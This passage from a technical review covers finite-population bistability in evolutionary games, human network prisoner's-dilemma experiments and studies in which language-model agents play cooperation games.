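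Breakdowns were typically separated by either about 8 or about 1,900 rounds. Random two-way shortcuts between players roughly halved the longer wait. They also lengthened recovery at one of two temptation values (1.3 and 1.45) and shortened it at the other, but the paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about which. When players revised their strategies in random order, breakdowns were rarer and milder.

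### Why a finite population forgets its start

A finite population's long-run behavior does not depend on its initial state if random changes can take it from any arrangement of strategies to any other, as with the aspiration rule at positive θ. Under imitation, this requires mutation. Without mutation, the initial state still influences whether the population ends in full cooperation or full defection.

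How long the memory lasts depends on the size of the population. Take the well-mixed Stag Hunt with T = 0.5, where cooperators earn ρ − 0.5 more per partner than defectors. Let players copy each other according to the Fermi formula, with θ in units of payoff per partner, and let mutations be very rare. The number of cooperators is then exp((ρ − 0.5)/θ) times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one. To leave full cooperation, the population has to move against these odds until ρ is one half. Multiplying the odds over all N/2 steps gives a lifetime that grows as

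exp(N / 8θ).

At θ = 0.5, going from 50 to 100 players makes the lifetime about 270,000 times as long. *Spatial effect on stochastic dynamics of bistable evolutionary games* (Ohtsuki and Kato, 2014) derives this exponential growth of lifetime with the number of players for coordination games in general.

The effect of the initial state therefore depends on the order in which population size and run length grow. If N is fixed, this effect disappears as the run gets longer. If the run length is fixed and N grows, the population follows the force equation more closely and stays near the first attracting state it reaches, so the initial state matters throughout the run. Bistability in the strict sense occurs in this second limit, and in a finite population the two states are metastable.

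The prisoner's dilemma can also have two such states if pairs play it repeatedly. Suppose some players always defect, while others cooperate first and then repeat their partner's last move. With the payoffs of the example game, two rounds per pair are enough for a population of either type to resist a few players of the other. For games of this kind, DeVille and Galiardi (2015), in *Finite-size effects and switching times for Moran dynamics with mutation*, show that an infinite population stays in one of the two states, while a large finite one jumps between them at long intervals.

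The level of noise adds another choice about the order in which limits are taken. Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof (2006), in *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability*, find that in several well-mixed models the outcome depends on the product of population size and selection strength, which is the weight of payoffs in the players' choices. Chance can easily move a population between states when this product is far below 1, while a population with a product far above 1 behaves as if it were infinite.

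Miękisz's *Statistical mechanics of spatial evolutionary games* gives an example on a square lattice with three strategies, A, B and C. Players get the same payoff when everyone plays B as when everyone plays C, but a player surrounded by C can make two mistakes that lose little payoff, and a player surrounded by B only one. When the noise goes to zero in a population of fixed size, B and C each prevail half of the time. When the noise is low but fixed and the population is large enough, almost everyone plays C, because many more arrangements are close to universal C.

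On a network, adding players does not always make a state last longer. So and colleagues also studied players spread along a line. If the line is long enough, the population can change state through a critical nucleus, a local patch just large enough to grow. A longer line has more places for such a patch to form, so the lifetime of one of the two states stops growing with N, the number of players. Scale-free networks lie in between, at least in the Snowdrift game, where Assaf and Mobilia (2012), in *Metastability and anomalous fixation in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, found a lifetime that grows as a stretched exponential, the exponential of a power of N.

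### Four tests

Two attracting states and a slow approach to one state give different results when an experimenter changes how the simulation is run:

| Test | Two attracting states | One attracting state, approached slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the distribution of ρ over runs | Two peaks | One peak, or several that move |
| Run for longer | Peaks stay where they are | Peaks drift towards a common value |
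| Add players | Flips become much rarer in a well-mixed population | The drift takes about as long as before |
| Sweep a parameter in both directions | A gap remains in slower sweeps | The gap closes in slower sweeps |

In a finite population the left column holds only for runs shorter than the lifetimes of the two states.

The distribution of final states matters because the mean can describe a state that no run reaches. If half the runs end at 0 and half at 1, the mean is 0.5. Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (2017) found such a case in *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks*. They simulated 1,000 imitating players on scale-free networks with T = 1.25, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.25. From ρ0 = 0.2, the mean over 500 runs was 0.186, but 407 runs ended in full defection and 93 in full cooperation. From ρ0 = 0.8, the mean was 0.974. They also measured the average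 force on ρ in the simulations, which pushed the population toward full defection below ρ = 0.40 and toward full cooperation above it.

Ichinose and colleagues then let the revising player flip its strategy with probability 0.01 after each revision. Mutation favours neither strategy, but near full cooperation it mostly creates defectors and near full defection it mostly creates cooperators, so it pushes ρ away from both ends. The average force now had only one stable point, and runs from both starts reached a mean of about 0.475. They conclude that mutation turns bistability into coexistence on scale-free networks. At T = 1.005, the two strategies already coexisted without mutation on random regular networks and lattices. Adding mutation lowered ρ from 0.58 to 0.41 on random regular networks and from 0.55 to 0.28 on lattices, which they attribute to the break-up of cooperator clusters.

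The distribution test also applies to the simulated mean of 0.475, which is far from the stable point of the average force at 0.142. Both starts gave this mean, but so would a population that kept moving between a low and a high level. A histogram of ρ would show whether the population stayed near one level or moved between two. In the study by Holme and colleagues, the histogram supports several coexisting levels, and many short runs gave the same histogram as a single long run.

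Longer simulations can show that a seemingly stable level of cooperation is temporary. *Evolutionary Games on Networks* simulates imitators with θ = 0.1 and no mutation, whose population must end in full cooperation or full defection. For some payoffs, average cooperation over 1,000 runs settled at an intermediate level and moved away from it only much later. The time to reach full cooperation or full defection rose sharply at certain payoffs and became extremely long in larger populations. The common practice of discarding 10,000 rounds and averaging over the next 1,000 cannot distinguish such a plateau from a final state.

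The speed of a sweep matters in the same way as the length of a run. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues chose steps small enough to keep the population close to a steady state, but they report no comparison of fast and slow sweeps. Repeated cycles on the same network gave nearly the same curves, which rules out chance as the cause of the gap between the upward and downward curves, but not slow change. Their rule also lacks mutation. Even a low mutation rate would place new cooperators throughout the network, where they could start clusters, and would probably narrow the gap at high temptations. Their result is therefore good evidence that a population's history matters under pure imitation, but weaker evidence for two attracting states.

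Increasing the number of players helps distinguish runs that settle at two different levels of cooperation from ordinary scatter around one level. If half the runs have cooperation levels near 0.9 and half near 0.3, the standard deviation between runs is about 0.3 at any size, while scatter around a single level usually falls as 1/√N. *Generic finite size scaling for discontinuous nonequilibrium phase transitions into absorbing states* (2015) explains how to estimate the jump in an infinite system from the smoother curves of finite ones.

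In the model with a cost per link, the critical cost depends on N. With 12 neighbours and T = 1.5, the formula above gives a critical cost of 0.55 for 10,000 players and 0.76 for a million, so an experimenter would have to find it again at each size before counting flips. Miękisz and colleagues started every run at ρ0 = 0.5 and averaged over 50 runs, so the only evidence for two states in this model is the single run that moves between them.

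The breakdowns that Kim and colleagues found would also occur in a larger population, because the influential player reaches a fifth of the others however many there are. But the low level of cooperation is not an attracting state, since the population leaves it within a few rounds.

Sweeping a parameter in both directions shows whether a jump involves two coexisting states. In *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* (2023), some games have two players and others three. When the share of three-player games passes a threshold, a state with at least half the players cooperating appears abruptly, but full defection remains stable. Cooperation then survives only if enough players cooperate at the start, and sweeping the share down and then up should give different paths.

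*Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma* (Das Bairagya, Newton and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a jump in cooperation without a second coexisting state. Players on a ring play the benefit-cost game with their two neighbours. With probability p, the revising player and one neighbour look for a joint change that harms neither and benefits at least one. Otherwise the player chooses its own best reply, which is to defect. If two adjacent defectors both switch to cooperation, each gains b from the other and loses c on each of its two links, so they switch only when b is greater than 2c. When b is less than 2c, two adjacent cooperators agree to defect.

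Whether the transition is continuous depends on which parameter changes. If b passes 2c at a fixed p between 0 and 1, ρ jumps from 0 to

ρ = (7p + 2 − √(4 + 12p − 15p²)) / (8p + 2),

which is 0.16 at p = 0.1 and 0.5 at p = 0.5. If p instead rises from 0 while b is above 2c, ρ grows continuously, at first as 2p. The formula comes from an approximation that tracks pairs of neighbours, and it agrees closely with simulations of 100 players.

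Only one state is stable on each side of b = 2c, so cooperation should jump at the same value whether b is raised or lowered. Full defection does not trap the population above this value, because any two adjacent defectors can agree to cooperate. The exception is p = 1, where nobody revises alone. The population then stops changing once no two neighbours both defect (for b above 2c) or both cooperate (for b below 2c). Many arrangements meet either condition, so the initial state and the order of revisions can decide which one the population ends in.

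## Experiments with people and with language-model agents

The rule that players follow determines whether initial conditions matter and whether cooperation changes abruptly where payoffs tie. To find out which rule people follow, researchers have paid volunteers to play the game on networks, recorded every choice and compared them with each rule's predictions.

### Do people copy the best earner?

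*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment with 400 biology students in groups of 16. Each group played on a 4 × 4 lattice for 25 rounds, with T = €0.40, R = €0.30, P = €0.10 and S = 0. In 15 groups the players kept the same four neighbours, and in the other 10 they moved to a new position every round. About 70% cooperated in the first round in both treatments. Cooperation then declined, with no significant difference between the two.

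For the groups with fixed neighbours, the researchers checked how many of the 5,760 decisions agreed with copying the best earner. At first 62% agreed and 38% did not. The share that disagreed fell by about 4% of its value each round, to roughly 15% in the last round. With only two strategies, half of all random choices agree with the rule by chance, so the implied share of random choices is twice the share that disagreed, or 76% at the start and about 30% at the end. Simulated players with this much randomness reproduced the decline, with almost no difference between fixed and changing neighbours. In simulations by Ichinose and colleagues, an error rate of 0.01 was enough to merge two final states on scale-free networks.

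Some of these switches cannot be copying. Defectors surrounded by four defectors switched 25% of the time, and cooperators surrounded by four cooperators switched 28% of the time, although the second figure is based on only 45 cases. An aspiration level between P and R would explain why the defectors switched, since they earn only P, but not why the cooperators did, since they earn R.

Players responded weakly to payoffs. With payoffs in euros, a Fermi formula fitted to the data gives a player a probability of about 77% of adopting the strategy of a neighbour who earned €1 more. In the scaling of Khalil and colleagues, this corresponds to θ ≈ 0.5, ten times the value at which the last cooperators disappeared in their prisoner's dilemma. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the decisions in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and found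 that players revised their choices in the same way in both treatments.

*Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) provides further evidence for imitation. It compares two treatments of a lattice experiment, one in which players saw their neighbours' payoffs and one in which they did not. Players who saw the payoffs tended to imitate more successful neighbours. Imitation therefore seems to be part of people's behaviour when they have this information, along with much else.

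### Larger networks and two different starts

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, put 169 students on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each. The students played a weak prisoner's dilemma that paid 7 cents for mutual cooperation, 10 cents to a defector who met a cooperator and nothing otherwise, so T = 1.43 when R is scaled to 1. They played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 rounds with neighbours who changed every round, then 58 rounds with new fixed neighbours.

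The first part of the experiment began with more than 50% cooperation and levelled off after about 25 rounds. The last part began at 32% and levelled off sooner. Both ended close to the 20% seen throughout the middle part. On the same lattice with the same payoffs, simulated players who copied the best earner ended with either no cooperation or nearly full cooperation, depending on the initial conditions, and never at the level people reached.

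More than 70% of the students' choices were consistent with copying the best earner. The share was about as high after the researchers shuffled the players' positions in the data while keeping each player's sequence of choices, so chance can explain it.

This is the closest these experiments come to comparing starting levels, and it suggests that the initial level of cooperation does not affect the level people later reach. However, the players who started lower already had 107 rounds of experience, and they may have reached the same level because they had learned what to expect.

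*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment with the same payoffs and 1,229 students from 42 high schools in Aragón, Spain. Of these, 625 played on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 played on a network with hubs, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. On both networks, cooperation started at around 60%, dropped quickly to 40% and declined slowly to about 30% over 51 rounds. Simulations had predicted much higher levels, especially on the network with hubs.

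The two cooperation curves were nearly identical. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute the slightly lower cooperation on the lattice to its slightly lower starting level, which would mean that the initial difference had a small effect that lasted for 51 rounds. A small difference between the two groups of students would produce the same result. The largest payoff difference a player saw among their neighbours did not predict their next move.

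*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits a different model to these data, in which players weigh their own gain against conformity with others. The paper concludes that this balance can place human groups near a critical point, where a small change in motives could have a large effect on cooperation. This is inferred from the fitted model, since the experiment used only one set of payoffs.

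### When a fixed network helps

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that earlier experiments had used the wrong payoffs. They started from the rule that cooperation needs b/c to exceed the degree k. In their first experiment, 109 people in groups of about eight sat on a ring with k = 2 and b/c = 6 and played 50 rounds. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed but declined when players changed places every round.

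The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online and varied k and b/c separately, setting each to 2, 4 or 6. Four groups of about 24 people played each combination for 15 rounds. Where b/c was above k, cooperation adjusted at first and then stayed level in the second half. Where b/c was equal to k or lower, cooperation kept falling. Cooperators formed clusters only where b/c was above k, and under that condition defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators.

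The rule can be applied to payoffs that do not reduce to a benefit and a cost. The ratio b/c is then replaced by

(R + T − P − S) / (T + P − R − S),

which equals b/c in the benefit-cost game and 17/3, or 5.67, for payoffs of 7, 10, 0 and 0.

| Experiment | Degree k | b/c or its equivalent | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 3 | Declines over 25 rounds |
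| Grujić and colleagues | 8 | 5.67 | Falls to about 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 4 | 5.67 | Falls to about 30% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, unequal degrees | 3.13 on average | 5.67 | Falls to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, first experiment | 2 | 6 | High and level |

The first two declines fit the rule, but those in the high schools do not. Rand and colleagues point out that Gracia-Lázaro's team ran only one population on each network, and that high-school students may have experimented more than older players. Experimentation breaks up clusters, because a cooperator among cooperators may suddenly defect. In Rand's groups with b/c above k, such players defected 5.1% of the time. At that rate, theory requires b/c to exceed 4.99, rather than 4, when k = 4. Slightly more experimentation would raise the requirement past 5.67, so the explanation is plausible, but nobody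 has tested it directly. The result is hard to attribute to chance, because two populations of 600 people produced almost the same curve.

Rand and colleagues also note that when b/c exceeds k, a cooperator with just one cooperating neighbour earns more than the zero it would get if everybody defected. Someone who only wants to avoid a loss would therefore keep cooperating. This is the aspiration rule with an aspiration just below P, so the success of the condition b/c > k does not show that people imitate.

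### Conditional cooperation and one's own last move

Conditional cooperators are more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours cooperated in the previous round. Grujić and colleagues found that this held only for players who had also cooperated in that round. After defecting, players cooperated with a low probability, which stayed level or fell slightly as more neighbours cooperated. They call this moody conditional cooperation. In the first part of their experiment, 125 of the 169 students behaved in this way, 41 defected always or mostly, and 3 cooperated always or mostly. In the last part, the numbers were 91, 69 and 9. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern on both their networks.

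The rule needs three numbers. After cooperating, a player cooperates again with probability r + px, where x is the fraction of its neighbours who cooperated. After defecting, it cooperates with probability q. In a well-mixed population, the cooperator fraction in the next round is

ρ′ = ρ(r + pρ) + (1 − ρ)q.

With r = 0.3, p = 0.4 and q = 0.2, for example, a population that starts at 0.7 goes to 0.47, 0.33, 0.28 and 0.26, while one that starts at 0.1 goes to 0.21 and 0.24. Both approach 0.25. Populations approach a single steady level from any start whenever q > 0, p ≥ 0 and r + p < 1. The change ρ′ − ρ is then positive at ρ = 0, negative at ρ = 1 and convex in ρ, so it crosses zero exactly once. For moody conditional cooperators of this kind, the initial level of cooperation affects only the time they take to reach the steady level. Payoffs do not appear in the rule, so it gives no reason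 to expect a jump in cooperation where two payoffs tie, unless the payoffs change r, p or q.

The network matters little for the same reason. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulated mixtures of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, and found the same level of cooperation in a well-mixed population as on very different networks. Real groups took longer to settle than the four or five rounds of the example. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suggest that some players gradually changed from conditional cooperators to defectors.

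Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, asked which learning process could produce such players. They simulated 1,000 players with the payoffs of the example game. Each player had its own q, p and r and revised them after every round. Under five kinds of imitation, the result usually depended on the network, and the surviving values of q, p and r differed from run to run. When players instead moved towards the best reply to their neighbours' last choices, everyone ended up defecting.

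Only learning from one's own payoffs matched the experiments. After each round, a player becomes more likely to repeat its choice if the payoff exceeded its aspiration, and less likely if the payoff fell short. Suppose the aspiration is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and a player with q = 0.3 has just switched from defection to cooperation. If all its neighbours cooperated, its payoff exceeded the aspiration by 0.5, and q rises to 0.335. If none did, its payoff fell short by 1, and q falls to 0.27.

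With an aspiration midway between P and R, cooperation settled at around 30% on every network, and q, p and r settled near the values fitted to the human data, whatever their initial distribution. An aspiration between R and T led to about 50% cooperation. With an aspiration between S and P, cooperation survived only on fixed networks. Cimini and Sánchez counted this dependence on the network against that aspiration level because experiments had not yet shown it, but Rand's experiment, published later that year, did show it. All their simulations started with half of the players cooperating, so the match with the human data was not tested at other values of ρ0.

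Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, assume even less of their players. Each player has a single probability of cooperating, adjusts it according to whether the last payoff was satisfying, and does not have to know what the neighbours did. The moody pattern follows from the payoffs. With the payoffs of the high-school experiment and an aspiration of 3 units per neighbour, a player with two cooperators among four neighbours earns 3.5 per neighbour by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Both payoffs are satisfying, so the player tends to repeat the choice. With one cooperating neighbour, the payoffs are 1.75 and 2.5, and the player tends to switch. More cooperative neighbours therefore make cooperators more likely to keep cooperating and defectors more likely to keep defecting.

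Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, tested the reinforcement-learning account on people who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, and concluded that the data supported it. Reinforcement learning can also reproduce the effect that Rand found. In simulations reported in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, players on a ring with k = 2 cooperated more with fixed neighbours than with shuffled ones at b/c = 6, but not at b/c = 2.

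### Language models as players

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated the high-school experiment with nine open-weight large language models in place of the volunteers, using the same two networks and payoffs of 7, 10, 0 and 0. Each player was a separate copy of a model, and its prompt listed its neighbours' last choices and payoffs. It answered with one of two colours, which was meant to make the model less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma.

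The models cooperated at very different levels on the lattice. Qwen3 32B cooperated most, and Llama 4's level was closest to the students'. Cooperation among the Llama 4 players dropped early and then levelled off, as it had among people, and the two networks again gave similar results.

| Network with fixed neighbours | Mean cooperation, people | Mean cooperation, Llama 4 | Spread between players, people | Spread between players, Llama 4 |
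|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Unequal degrees | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the players' individual cooperation rates. For Llama 4 players on the lattice it was about 0.064, the value expected if every player had cooperated independently with the same probability in each of 51 rounds. The copies of the model differed little from one another, whereas the students included habitual defectors and a few habitual cooperators.

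The models also responded to their neighbours differently from people. Their responses were often steeper and nonlinear, so the argument for a single resting level does not cover them. Suppose players cooperate with probability 0.05 after defecting. After cooperating, they cooperate again with probability 0.98 if at least half of their neighbours did, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. In a well-mixed population, cooperation then settles at 0.71 if it starts at one half or above, and at 0.05 if it starts lower. It is not known whether any language model responds this sharply, but a model can match the human average and still depend on the initial level of cooperation in a way that people do not.

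*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) placed language models on small-world, scale-free and Erdős–Rényi networks that changed during the game. The players knew neither the structure of the network nor the number of rounds. When different models shared a network, Mistral cooperated in 94% to 100% of its choices and Phi3 in 28% to 37%. When all players ran on the same model, Mistral always cooperated, and Llama3 nearly always did, except on the Erdős–Rényi network, where its rate was 86%. The choice of model mattered much more than the network. Full cooperation among copies of Mistral could mean that they cooperate whatever happens, or that they reciprocate and happened to start by cooperating. Only a run that begins with defection could distinguish these explanations. *NetworkGames* (2025) gives its language-model players different personalities, which is another source of variation.

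### Setting the start on purpose

In all of these experiments, with people or with language models, the players chose their own first moves, so the researchers did not set the starting fraction of cooperators. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* lists possible reasons why experiments and theory disagree, including the share and position of the initial cooperators, low benefit-cost ratios, and players who respond to actions instead of payoffs.

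To test whether the outcome depends on initial conditions, experimenters could have the computer make everyone's choice in the first round or two, with the share and positions of cooperators drawn at random, and tell the players that it had done so. They could also add artificial players with fixed strategies, which Rand and colleagues propose as a way to help clusters of cooperators form. Sorting volunteers by their own first choice would not be a good test, because people who cooperate unprompted probably also behave differently later.

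The payoffs should be ones for which the rules disagree, and Rand's ring with k = 2 and b/c = 6 is a good candidate. Let c = 1 and suppose that players follow the aspiration rule at θ = 0 with an aspiration just below 0. Only cooperators without a cooperating neighbour then defect, as on the lattice at low aspirations, so the final fraction is

ρ = ρ0[1 − (1 − ρ0)²],

which is 7% from a start of 20% and 77% from a start of 80%. Moody conditional cooperators with a linear response would reach the same level from both.

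Rand's data weakly support the second outcome. Where b/c was above k, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time, and defectors whose neighbours all defected switched to cooperation 17.4% of the time. If everyone switched at these rates, the difference in cooperation between two starting conditions would shrink by more than a fifth each round and almost vanish within 15 rounds. The estimate is crude because players with mixed neighbourhoods switch at other rates.

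Such an experiment would need long runs and many groups. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010) reports simulations in which payoffs recover only after about 40 rounds when players also interact with themselves, and it recommends at least 60 rounds to observe the recovery. Each group counts as one observation, however many people it contains. Running ten groups of 24 people at each of three starting levels of cooperation would need 720 volunteers, and adding a control with shuffled neighbours would double that. Ten groups per starting level would give a first indication of whether final cooperation levels cluster around one value or two.

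The test is much easier to run with language models. The prompt describes the previous round, so a researcher can write any opening round into it and repeat the same start as often as needed. Each model would need its own test, and for models that almost always cooperate, the informative starts are those close to full defection.
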